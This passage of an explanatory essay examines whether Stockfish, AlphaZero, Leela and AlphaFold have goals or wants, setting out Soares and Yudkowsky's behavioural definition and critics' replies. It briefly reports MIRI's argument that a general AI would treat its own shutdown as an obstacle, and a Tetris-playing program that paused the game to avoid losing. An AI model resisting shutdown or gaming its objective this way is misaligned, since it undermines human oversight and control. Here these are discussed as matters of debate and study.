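# Whether capability implies agency: goals, preferences and survival drives in chess engines and AlphaFold

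## How chess engines and AlphaFold work, and what is being asked about them

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. AlphaFold is a family of programs from the AI company Google DeepMind that take a protein's chemical sequence and predict the shape it folds into. Engines have played better than the best humans for about two decades, and AlphaFold predicts shapes in minutes or hours that can take a laboratory months or years to establish. Both are narrow systems, meaning that their inputs and outputs all belong to one domain. Both are very capable within that domain, where capability means how well a system performs a task, regardless of what happens inside it.

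These programs are test cases for whether a system that is very good at something must therefore be an agent, meaning something that can properly be said to have goals and actions of its own. The answer depends a good deal on the program, since engines of nearly equal strength work in quite different ways, and AlphaFold works in yet another way.

### Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers have developed since 2008. Its move generator lists the legal moves in a position. Its search procedure plays those moves out on an internal board, then the replies, then the replies to the replies. Its evaluation function scores a position without looking any further ahead. Working out the consequences of future moves before choosing the present one is called look-ahead, and Stockfish's programmers wrote its look-ahead by hand.

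The search cannot run to the end of the game. Chess has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on machine learning in games. So the search stops at some depth, and the evaluation function scores the positions reached there, which programmers call the leaves of the tree. To see how the engine uses these scores to choose a move, suppose White has three moves, Black has two replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the six resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White.

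| White's move | Score after Black's reply 1 | Score after Black's reply 2 | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | +6.0 | −0.2 |
| C | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

Black moves second and does best with a low score, so each of White's moves is worth only the lower of its two numbers. White then plays C, which has the highest of these values, +0.7. This procedure, called minimax, scores each move as if Black will make the best reply, regardless of who the opponent is. Move B has by far the best average because one of Black's replies is a terrible blunder, but minimax does not use averages.

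Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program has found that A guarantees White +0.4 and that one reply to B holds White to −0.2, the other reply to B cannot change the decision, so the program never computes its score of +6.0. That saves one leaf in six. If the program had started with C, it would have needed only four leaves, which is why engines do a lot of work to predict the best move and search it first. In a tree thirty half-moves deep, the savings are enormous.

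Stockfish adds rules of thumb to this. It deepens the tree one level at a time, drops branches whose scores look hopeless, and searches moves near the end of its list less deeply. *Chess AI* (2021), by Maharaj, Polson and Turk, explains these rules and compares two engines on Plaskett's puzzle, an endgame problem that stumped a room of grandmasters in 1987 until Mikhail Tal solved it. Stockfish 14, searching to a nominal depth of 30 for a little over a minute on an ordinary processor, put White almost three pawns behind and did not have the winning knight check among its top five moves. At depth 39, after eighteen minutes, it scored the same check at +3.99. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to the rules of thumb, because the solution involves a sacrifice and sacrifices tend to land near the end of the list. The code and evaluation function were the same at both readings, and only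 the size of the search tree had changed.

Stockfish's evaluation function has changed more than its search. Up to version 11, it was a formula that experts wrote and tuned, based on concepts such as piece activity. In 2020 the project introduced a small neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, or weights, which a training procedure sets. According to Stockfish's announcement, *introducing nnue evaluation*, the network only assigns a value to a position, and the alpha-beta search uses that value to find a move.

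Training adjusts the weights of Stockfish's small network so that its scores for positions come closer to scores supplied in advance. For version 19, released in September 2026, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. The pressure to win acts on Stockfish largely through the people who maintain it. Volunteers propose changes to the code, and the project keeps a change only if tens of thousands of test games give good statistical evidence for it.

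### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017 with a training objective that includes winning. The program starts with the rules of chess and no human games. Its network takes in the current position and recent moves, and outputs a value and a policy. The value estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A policy is a rule that maps each situation a system meets to an action. AlphaZero's network expresses its policy as probabilities over 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program then removes the illegal ones.

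The program then plays millions of games against itself and adjusts the weights to reduce the following quantity, in the notation of Maharaj and colleagues:

$$(z-v)^2-\pi^{T}\log \mathbf{p}+c\|\theta\|^2$$

Here *z* is the actual result of the game and *v* is the value the network predicted, so the first term pulls predictions towards results. In the second term, π represents how much of the search each move received and **p** is the network's policy, so this term pulls the policy towards the moves the search favoured. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

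The scale for *z* (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win) is a simple utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. DeepMind's researchers specified this one, and much of the dispute about such systems is over whether that makes it the program's own.

At run time AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search in place of minimax. The program walks down the tree from the current position again and again. At each step it takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers: *Q*, the average value that earlier walks found beyond that move, and a bonus *U* for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has so far neglected. The bonus is

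$$U = k\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

where *P* is the policy's probability for the move, *N* the number of visits to it, *N*<sub>total</sub> the visits to all moves in that position and *k* a factor that grows slowly as the search goes on. On reaching a new position the program calls the network once and averages the resulting value into every move along the path.

Some invented figures make the balance easier to see. Take *k* as 1.25 and suppose that 100 walks have passed through a position.

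| Move | Visits *N* | Average value *Q* | Policy *P* | Bonus *U* | *Q* + *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Y | 30 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Z | 10 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The next walk goes through Z, which has done well on few visits. If Z keeps its average, it will keep getting visits and eventually have more than X. After the last walk, the program plays the move with the most visits.

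AlphaZero searches far more selectively than Stockfish. DeepMind's own paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reports that in the original tests AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. The same architecture also learned shogi and Go, and *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

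DeepMind never released AlphaZero's code, so volunteers built their own version, Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which has since far surpassed the original. On a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, Leela failed to find the forced mate even after searching 60 million positions. Its policy gave the winning check a probability of 7.4% and a knight capture 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search went into the capture. When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for it, Leela found the mate within 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed around 500 million. The two engines have the same nominal objective, but the moves each one misses depend on how it divides its search.

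### A network that plays without searching

Leela can play without search by choosing the move to which its policy network gives the highest probability. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network in this form in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It takes one board position and computes probabilities over the legal moves in a single forward pass, meaning one run through the layers.

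Such a network is trained to match the moves that a search favoured, but at run time the surrounding program builds no search tree and backs up no leaf scores. Any comparison of possible futures would have to happen inside the network's layers, where nobody programmed it. Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead there in difficult positions. Even so, an engine can keep much of its playing strength without the program's search, which is a reason for caution about locating its goal in that search.

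### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the protein's function largely depends on that shape. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply, but determining the shape by X-ray crystallography or electron microscopy is slow and sometimes fails.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, first searches databases for sequences related to the target protein, mostly from other species, and lines them up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. The alignment contains information about the protein's shape because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together. A mutation in one often survives only with a matching mutation in the other.

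A network of 48 successive blocks then updates two tables, using each to revise the other. One describes the aligned sequences. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target and comes to encode their relative positions. A second, smaller network turns the result into a 3D structure. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates them over eight rounds. The program then feeds its output back in at the beginning and repeats the whole computation, three times by default. It finally produces coordinates for the atoms, a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, and an estimate of the likely error in the relative position of each pair.

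Training compares these coordinates with structures that laboratories have determined and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The main term in the error score measures how far the predicted atoms lie from the known ones when the two structures are lined up on each amino acid in turn. Other terms train the network to fill in hidden parts of the alignment and to predict its own accuracy. DeepMind also added a large set of the network's own confident predictions to the training data.

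AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts the structures of complexes that proteins form with DNA, RNA, small drug-like molecules and ions. It relies less on the alignment and replaces the geometric stage with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. In training, the network receives known structures whose atoms have been randomly displaced and learns to undo the displacements. To make a prediction, it starts with atoms in random positions and removes this noise step by step. Different random starts can yield different structures, which the program ranks by confidence.

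AlphaFold repeatedly refines a guess, and in that limited respect it resembles a search. But it has no opponent and doesn't compare the consequences of alternative actions. Whether the refinement amounts to minimising some physical energy is a separate question.

### What lasts between runs, and what an output can do

None of these programs learns while people use it; the weights stay fixed after training. The programs differ slightly in what else they keep from one call to the next.

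| System | What lasts between calls, besides the weights | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | A table of positions already scored, and statistics that guide the search, until the user starts a new game | A move, a score and an expected line of play, as text |
| AlphaZero and Leela with search | The part of the tree that is still relevant after the moves played | A move, with Leela also giving a score and expected line |
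| Leela's policy network alone | Nothing | Probabilities over legal moves |
| AlphaFold 2 and 3 | Nothing | Atomic coordinates and confidence estimates |

A system's action space is the set of outputs it can produce. For a chess engine, these are the legal moves in the current position, perhaps twenty or forty. AlphaFold's possible arrangements of atoms could also be called an action space, though the word "action" already suggests agency. A chess engine runs on a computer that could send messages or copy files, but its move generator produces only chess moves, so its search contains nothing else. When Stockfish 19 receives a malformed position or command, it prints an error message and ends its own process, which its developers list among the improvements.

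A structure predicted by AlphaFold may lead a company to spend years on a drug, but it has this effect through people who read the prediction and decide what to do. AlphaFold receives no report of what they did.

### What "superhuman" means in each case

Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen led the human list with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Engines have their own lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Reckless at 4101, Stockfish 18 at 4093 and Leela at 4080 in Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting position. Leela's margin of error was 21 points, so it and Stockfish were practically level. In ordinary chess at a longer time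 limit, the same testing group rates Stockfish at around 3650.

A rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it, and hardly any games connect the engines' pool with the humans', so subtracting 2804 from one of these numbers does not give a reliable comparison. If one ignores this for illustration and uses the lower figure, the gap is 846 points, and the Elo formula gives the stronger side an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−846/400</sup>), or about 0.99 points per game.

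Direct evidence from games against humans is older but in some ways more persuasive. In 2014 Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played two games against Stockfish 5 with help from another engine and two with an extra pawn. He lost both pairs by 1.5 to 0.5. Stockfish has improved with nearly every release since. Its developers describe version 18 as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. They have an interest in saying so, but few grandmasters, if any, would disagree. Version 19 is up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18, which corresponds to scoring about 56% against it.

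Jenner and colleagues report that Leela's policy network, without search, has a rating of over 2600 on Lichess, a website where ratings tend to run higher than official ones. This rating shows very strong play but not superhuman play, so on this evidence only the network and search together can be called superhuman.

AlphaFold's predictions are judged against experiments rather than human performance, because nobody predicts protein structures by eye. Every two years the organisers of a contest called CASP collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, and ask research groups to predict them. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Those figures are for single protein chains. Accuracy varies between proteins and along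 the same chain, so the confidence scores matter in practice. AlphaFold is much faster than a laboratory and often close to it in accuracy.

### Three questions

When people ask whether Stockfish or AlphaFold "wants" anything, they may be asking whether it has preferences, a drive to survive, or feelings. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The question about preferences is whether some ranking of outcomes explains what the system does, and whether that ranking is the system's own. "Wanting" can be meant in a purely behavioural sense, as reliably steering towards an outcome, with no claim about inner desire. Stockfish looks like a good candidate because it explicitly ranks positions and uses the ranking to pick moves. The policy network is a harder case, and AlphaFold is harder still. In both, the most visible ranking is the one used in training, and training ends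 before anyone runs the program.

A preference alone is not enough to make a system act to stay on. Being switched off would also have to change the outcome the system computes, and one of its available outputs would have to prevent the shutdown. A chess program could rank checkmate above every other result and still have nothing in its search tree that represents its own process ending. A program might also protect itself without ranking outcomes at all, because a programmer set it to restart after every crash.

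Another question is whether the system experiences anything when it is losing or about to stop. Fear in this sense is an experience, and neither a ranking nor a self-protective routine establishes that the system has one. When chess commentators say that an engine is afraid of an attack on its king, they are looking at a score that has dropped by two pawns. The drop may well be evidence about preference, but it would appear whether or not the program felt anything.

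## The case that winning reliably is a form of wanting

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that a chess engine behaves as though it wants to win, and that "wanting" needs to mean only this behaviour when we are predicting what an AI will do. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has spent about two decades studying how to control AI that is more capable than people. Critics often attack a stronger claim than the one Soares and Yudkowsky make.

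Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, counts an AI as wanting an outcome if it reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. *Learning to Want*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives much the same definition and leaves open whether such an AI would also have feelings. Soares illustrates the idea with an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goal, even if they didn't know how it worked.

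Scholar's mate, a beginner's trap in chess, shows the same contrast. White advances the king's pawn, brings the bishop to c4 and the queen to h5, and then mates by capturing on f7 with the queen. A program that plays these four moves from a list will beat a careless opponent. But if Black answers the queen move by putting a pawn on g6, the pawn blocks the queen's path to f7, so the fourth move is illegal and the program has nothing else to play. Stockfish would retreat the queen and probably win later in another way. Both programs can deliver checkmate, but only Stockfish fits Soares's definition.

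Steering of this kind leaves a recognisable pattern in the data. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, describes a hypothetical researcher who records the weather, the gas consumption and the indoor temperature of a house with a thermostat. The indoor temperature is almost the same in cold weather, but gas consumption is much higher. The temperature stays steady because the heating varies. Stockfish's games against people would show a similar pattern. The opponent's opening would help very little in predicting who wins, but a great deal in predicting which moves the engine plays.

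### Three features of Stockfish

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a summary of the institute's views on AI risk, uses Stockfish as its example of goal-oriented behaviour. It defines such behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, and cites the engine's fixed objective, flexible tactics, and planning with foresight as signs of it.

Nothing an opponent does on the board will make Stockfish go easy out of fairness or mercy. MIRI concedes that this is obvious for a chess program, but spells it out because people are more tempted to assume human-like goals in systems that imitate humans. Stockfish's search always favors the higher score for its own side, and no chess move can alter that rule. People can still change the objective from outside the game, and a user can lower the engine's skill setting to make it choose weaker moves, but an opponent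 can do neither from the board.

MIRI observes that Stockfish changes its plans at once when someone interferes with them. It has hardly any plan to give up, because it runs a new search from the current position at every turn. It keeps a table of positions already scored, but nothing commits it to the line it expected. A human player who has spent twenty minutes preparing an attack may cling to it after it has stopped working. Stockfish has no such attachment to overcome, but on a behavioural definition its flexibility counts just as much as a human's.

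MIRI also credits the engine with anticipating obstacles and carrying out long plans, including "brilliant feints". A minimax search does literally anticipate obstacles, but "feint" is a poor word. A feint works by misleading someone, and minimax gives no extra score to a trap that a good opponent would see through. The supplement to the book handles this better. According to *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched for winning moves without distinguishing between "logical" and "creative" ones, and these tend to include the moves that people find inspired.

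Soares's definition of wanting concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require foresight. To the extent that Leela's policy network still wins against varied resistance when it plays without search, it wants to win by this definition, whether or not anything inside the network looks ahead. Foresight helps explain how Stockfish steers so well, but the definition would also apply to an engine that steered equally well without it.

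### Why success at long tasks looks like wanting

Soares was answering people who had noticed that the language models of 2023 showed little sign of wanting anything, and who asked when the researchers expecting "agents" would change their minds. He replied that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and that these two observations were more or less one fact. Chess programs were a partial exception on both counts. His argument can be set out as follows:

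1. A long task in a large and unfamiliar world brings obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system can succeed at such a task reliably only if it responds to obstacles as they arise and finds ways past them.
3. Its responses have to keep aiming at the same outcome, because a system that takes up a new target after each setback will miss the original one.
4. To keep bringing about an outcome despite varied obstacles is to want it in the behavioural sense.
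5. So a system that reliably succeeds at long tasks wants something in the behavioural sense, and the more its success depends on revising plans, the more want-like its behaviour will be.

Premise 4 is just the definition, and Soares says the point seems almost tautological to him. Premise 3 is hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which excludes other ways of succeeding, such as following a complete plan written beforehand or producing the whole answer in one step.

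For chess, a rough calculation supports premise 2. Suppose that a game lasts 40 moves, that the opponent has three reasonable replies at each turn, and that a program wants no search during play and so must store one prepared answer to every reply. The number of possible games it has to cover is

$$3^{40}\approx 1.2\times 10^{19}$$

Writing these out at a billion a second would take nearly four centuries. Many of the games pass through the same positions, which reduces the work, but three replies a turn is also a very low estimate. An engine avoids the problem by waiting for the actual reply and working out what follows from it. Soares made the same argument about science in an earlier comment, which readers quoted when discussing his post on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI. He argued that a research plan covering every possible experimental result would have to include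 the thinking each result called for, so it takes far less work to have a reasoner interpret the actual results as they arrive.

The conclusion does not establish what the system wants. Soares separately claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system can do well at its training target while pursuing something else. People's desires for good food and admiring friends once led to reproductive success, so an alien observer might have thought that early humans were pursuing reproduction itself. But people later invented birth control and used it to avoid reproducing.

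Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected in the LessWrong discussion that the definition is too easy to satisfy. A system might be very good at working out which action would produce the most X, and just as good when someone asks about Y. On Soares's definition, it would want whatever its user had last asked for, so the user could change what it wanted with a new request. Arguments that AI is dangerous need wants that people cannot control so easily, and Christiano thought that moving from the first kind of wanting to the second was a sleight of hand. One reply was that he had changed the subject, because Soares's question was whether a system could do such work without wanting anything at all. Another was that the answer depends on what counts as the system. A language model may have no goal of its own, while a larger program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step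 and carries out its suggestions pursues one.

This dispute is easier to judge in a chess engine than in a language model. If a programmer reversed the scores, the same search code would look for ways to lose, so Christiano is right that skill at reaching a goal does not determine what the goal is. But the Stockfish that people download scores winning positions higher, so the complete program does steer towards winning, which is all that Soares's definition requires. His argument gives no reason to think that a programmer would find this target hard to change.

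Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, stated the main idea more clearly when he reviewed Soares's post in December 2024. Language models do not seem to pursue long-term goals on their own, which relieves people worried about AI and disappoints investors who hope for an AI that can found and run a company. Both groups are reacting to the same property, so progress toward what the investors want takes away the other group's reason for relief. Byrnes thought the insight important but familiar, and he noted that the post does not prove that AI will end in disaster. He also found the post so unclear about what it was arguing against that he voted to exclude it from LessWrong's review of the best writing of 2023.

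### From a rock to a planner

Soares's definition allows for degrees of wanting, and *The Road to Wanting* arranges some examples in roughly increasing order, starting with a rock. A physicist may say that a rock "wants" to be nearer the centre of the Earth, but a rock that rolls into a hollow halfway down a mountain stays there. An object that kept changing course to avoid such hollows, and so reached the bottom from wherever it started, would show want-like behaviour.

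A thermostat does this in the simplest way. It turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F, so the house stays between the two in most weather. Two strips of different metals, welded together, bend as they warm or cool and trip a switch, so the device needs no number for the temperature. It does not predict the effect of heating, compare possible actions or learn from results. If the strips stick in their 67°F position, it will keep running the heater indefinitely.

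The golden digger wasp is the next step up. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a wasp leave a cricket at the entrance of her burrow and inspect the inside before dragging the cricket in. During the inspection, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. The wasp came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. The story became a favourite illustration of mindless behaviour, but retellings often left out that a wasp from another colony took the cricket straight inside after two or three repetitions. According to the supplement, the second wasp behaved as though she could learn that a policy had failed, but she may only have followed a slightly better set of reflexes, since nobody can tell the difference by examining a wasp's neurons.

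The beaver ranks above the wasp. It may try different ways to stop a leak in its dam, and after a few rotten twigs have snapped it may start looking for another kind. The supplement presents this as speculation that beaver experts will probably dispute. A planner ranks highest, because it predicts the consequences of its actions, evaluates them and searches for actions that lead to its goal. Learning the street map, for example, lets a driver make new journeys instead of only the one memorised as "sharp left at the gas station". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each small step in this direction brings enough benefit to justify the resources it uses. If flexibility had been useless until it reached the human level, mice would not have kept brains that take more energy to run than a spider's.

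Chess engines do not fit neatly on this ladder. Stockfish belongs at the top for planning, since it searches through future positions far more thoroughly than any beaver, but it is much worse at learning from experience. Given the same version, a single processor thread, a fixed amount of search and an empty hash table, it will play the same move in the same position every time. Someone who beat it under those conditions could win the same game forty times in a row, because the engine would repeat its losing moves, much like Fabre's first wasp. A system can evidently plan extremely well with little ability to learn from failure, yet the ladder treats the two abilities as rising together. This does not undermine the claim that Stockfish steers the game.

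### What Deep Blue steered and what its engineers wanted

An engineering project can involve several goals at once, and it is easy to attribute the wrong one to the machine. *The Road to Wanting* separates the engineers' goals from Deep Blue's. The engineers wanted to beat Kasparov and so gain scientific fame, win promotion at IBM and advance knowledge. Deep Blue, not the engineers, searched the tree of possible moves and steered the game, but it did not want the engineers to become famous.

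The same holds for later engines. Stockfish's volunteers choose code changes that raise its rating, and Stockfish selects moves. AlphaZero adds another layer, because a training procedure set its weights. Even if one of these processes aims at something, its product may not aim at the same thing. For example, a thermostat contains no prediction that the heater will warm the house, although its designer made one.

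Even on the board, the outcome an engine steers towards may differ from the one its makers intended. Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, and *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* quotes his account of it. After losing the first game, he tried to deny the machine "any concrete goal to calculate toward". He wrote that when it could not find a way to win material, attack the king or meet some other programmed priority, it drifted without a plan. If he was right, the Deep Blue of 1996 pursued what its evaluation function rewarded, and pursued winning only as far as that led to it. This qualification is real but modest, because an improved Deep Blue won the rematch a year later and today's engines leave people far fewer quiet positions to exploit.

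Kasparov also wrote in 1996 that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the board, after Deep Blue offered a pawn sacrifice he thought no machine would make. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that his surprise shows how little a strong player's method has to resemble a human one. An ambitious young player who lost all love of chess and all desire to be the best would probably stop improving. Deep Blue never had that love or desire, and its programmers understood the code well enough to be sure of that. It still played at Kasparov's level because its persistence came from a search that ran every turn and needed no motivation.

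### How far the claim extends

MIRI calls Stockfish goal-oriented without claiming that it is conscious or enjoys winning, and without treating it as dangerous. MIRI says Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates the pieces or its opponent. It argues that goal-oriented behaviour is close to necessary for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in every field, but not sufficient, or Stockfish would already be a superintelligence.

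The claim is also limited to the chessboard. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Deep Blue as steering the chessboard and attribute no concern with anything else to it. A reader on LessWrong objected that a chess program does not want to win, since it will do nothing to stop someone from flipping the board over. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that fact, but they disagree with him about whether "want" is still the right word. MIRI also argues that a more general system would treat its own shutdown as one more obstacle, but that argument depends on premises about what the system can represent and do, and Stockfish's skill at chess does not establish them.

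### Whether the argument covers AlphaFold

AlphaFold is at least as impressive as Stockfish, but the argument gives almost no reason to say it wants anything. MIRI uses the chess engine as its example of a system with a goal, and mentions protein-structure prediction only as a field in which AI passed the top human professionals after little or no time at their level.

AlphaFold seems to fit one half of Soares's definition. It produces accurate structures from a very wide range of sequences, which might count as reaching one outcome from many starting points. But a pocket calculator gives correct sums for a very wide range of numbers, and few people would say that it wants them to be correct. The other half of the definition requires obstacles to get round, and neither the calculator nor AlphaFold has any. A difficult protein is a harder input, but nothing reacts to the program's attempt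 or pushes the prediction off course. If the prediction is wrong, AlphaFold gets no feedback and does not try something else.

Premise 2 of Soares's argument does not apply to AlphaFold. The task is hard, but the program receives all its information at the start and returns its whole answer in one call, so it can succeed without responding to anything unforeseen. The argument is about long tasks in a surprising world and does not imply that every capable system must want something. Its critics have sometimes read it that way, perhaps because nearly all of Soares's examples of capability involve long tasks with surprises.

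AlphaFold's training steered the network's weights towards low error, but it does not follow that the finished network has low error as a goal or steers towards anything. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same distinction for Deep Blue.

Leela's policy network complicates this way of dividing the cases. Like AlphaFold, it returns its answer in a single call, and within that call it faces no more obstacles than AlphaFold does. But during a game, the surrounding program calls the network again after every reply by the opponent, and each call deals with the consequences of the last. The steering appears over the whole series of calls, as the moves keep tending towards a win despite the opponent's interference. AlphaFold's successive calls usually concern unrelated proteins, so they form no such series. A laboratory could use AlphaFold to design a drug by repeatedly predicting a structure, testing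 a molecule and changing it. That process would steer towards an outcome, but as long as chemists chose each change, they would be doing the steering.

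## The case that these systems have no goals

Many people who know exactly how a chess engine works deny that it has any goal. Their reasons differ, and answering one may not answer the others. Probably the most common is that an engine that really wanted to win would care about what happens away from the board.

### What an engine ignores

The LessWrong reader who told Soares that a chess program will not stop anyone from flipping the board was making a short version of this argument. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the same forum, makes it at length in response to MIRI's use of Stockfish as an example. The post lists what a program would do if it were trying to win: protest an opponent's illegal moves or make illegal moves itself, try to frustrate human opponents and bait weak ones into mistakes, and look for more games, because more games mean more wins. Engines do none of this,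 and the post argues that a deeper network or longer training would not change this, because nothing in the training environment rewards such behaviour.

The author adds that the program gets no reward for winning after training and does not know that successive boards come from the same game. These points are weaker. Without reward the program stops learning, but it still chooses the moves it learned to choose, and AlphaZero's network receives recent moves along with the current position. The point about illegal moves is harder to dismiss, because Stockfish 19 quits on malformed input, which is odd behavior for a program pursuing a win.

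The reader who raised the flipped board posed a dilemma to Soares. If a chess program counts as wanting to win, then knowing that an AI "wants" something doesn't help us predict what it will do in the real world. If the program doesn't count, then an AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything. Another reader agreed that the program wants to win but rejected the conclusion. He replied that training limits what a chess program can know and come to value, so in the behavioural sense it wants to win within the space where it operates. That seems right. If we know that Stockfish wants to win, we can predict a lot about what it will do on the chessboard, which is as far as its inputs and outputs reach.

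Tom Murphy, a computer scientist, wrote a program that played Nintendo games by pressing the controller's buttons. In Tetris, it would pause the game to avoid losing. A chess engine might well do the same if its moves included a pause button and its search could work out what the button did. This suggests that what an engine ignores depends at least partly on which outputs its programmers gave it.

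### What training leaves open

The same post also questions which goal training could have given an engine. It grants that, among valid chess moves, a bot does optimise winning, or something close to it. But many utility functions would produce the same moves while differing about everything outside chess, and only a few of them would look like "trying to win" in the wider world. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well.

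Three invented utility functions make the point concrete.

| Event | Wants wins by any means | Cares only about the board | Would rather be interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a game | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Draws a game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loses a game | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Someone flips the board in a winning position | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Someone offers another game | +1 | 0 | −2 |

AlphaZero's training games contain only the first three events. All three functions give each finished game the same score, so the training procedure cannot favour one over another. The author sees no mechanism that would pick out the first column, and argues that any neurons devoted to the real world would be wasted because they could have been used for chess. This has some support from AlphaZero's training formula, which includes a term that keeps the weights small. A weight that did not help predict results or moves would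 therefore tend to shrink towards zero.

The author's point can be taken further for a chess engine. The program never receives a flipped board as an input, so neither its behavior nor its weights could tell us which column is correct. It makes more sense to think that the engine has no preferences about anything beyond the board than that it has some with unknown values. But a preference with a limited scope is still a preference, just as a person can have firm views about wine and none about rugby.

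The author calls an AI "goal-oriented" if its utility function has a simple description, and this definition leads to a similar conclusion. "Trying to win" explains an engine's choice of moves very well, but it predicts badly in the real world, where the engine takes none of the many actions that would help it win. However, "picks the legal move most likely to lead to a win" is nearly as short, and it predicts both the engine's play and its indifference to flipped boards. The author partly allows for this when he says that the bot's goal, if it has one, is very different from simply winning. So the argument shows that Stockfish does not have the goal of winning by any means available, but Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed that it did.

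### Few outputs or narrow training

One reader replied on LessWrong that MIRI was claiming only that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is among valid chess moves. A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* confirmed this reading. The author had said he thought many people, including Yudkowsky, believed that even a chess bot would become dangerous with enough optimisation, but the staff member had never heard anyone express that belief.

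According to the staff member, chess systems are safe because they have a very small action space, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". Someone can generate all of a chess program's possible outputs in advance and check whether any of them is liable to kill everyone. AlphaZero's network can express 4,672 moves, few enough that a person could read them all in an afternoon. Nobody can do that for a general system, which has far too many possible outputs, each of which may have different effects in every setting. The staff member suspected that the author had confused generality with pursuing goals.

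The author answered that the narrowness of the training environment matters more than the number of outputs, which he considered the wrong criterion. A large language model trained to play chess well could still output any text. He predicted that it would not come to prefer chess or want to win, either in its behavior or in how it described itself, because the training would not reward those preferences. At most it might acquire some search routines useful for other tasks. He reported no experiment to test this prediction, though it sounds plausible for modest amounts of training.

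AlphaFold supports his objection to simply counting outputs. For a protein of 300 amino acids, it returns positions for more than two thousand atoms. The possible results are too numerous to list, yet nobody expects AlphaFold to start acting on its own. A system with only two outputs, one of which launches a missile, would need extremely careful handling. Chess moves are harmless because of how little they can do. The staff member's procedure accounts for this by including a check of each output, but "small action space" is a misleading name for the result.

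Neither criterion establishes whether a chess engine has a goal. The staff member's reply explains how an engine could have one and still be harmless, so the author cannot treat its harmlessness as evidence that it has none. The author fairly objects that *The Problem* uses the word "goal" some eighty times without defining it. If a goal-oriented system is one that moves towards some outcome more than away from it, almost any useful machine qualifies, and it would be a mistake to predict its long-term behaviour from that alone. The staff member agreed that the concept is not simple, and said that people at MIRI usually discuss how "coherent" an agent is, meaning how robustly it pursues its objective. Stockfish is very coherent in this sense when it plays chess, but the concept does not apply to it outside the game.

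### Only following instructions

Someone could accept everything Soares says about an engine's behaviour and still deny that it wants anything, because of how it works. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes this argument in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post he wrote after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks of computing as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads input, consults its memory and produces output according to simple instructions. He argues that such a machine has no wants or desires because it only follows its instructions.

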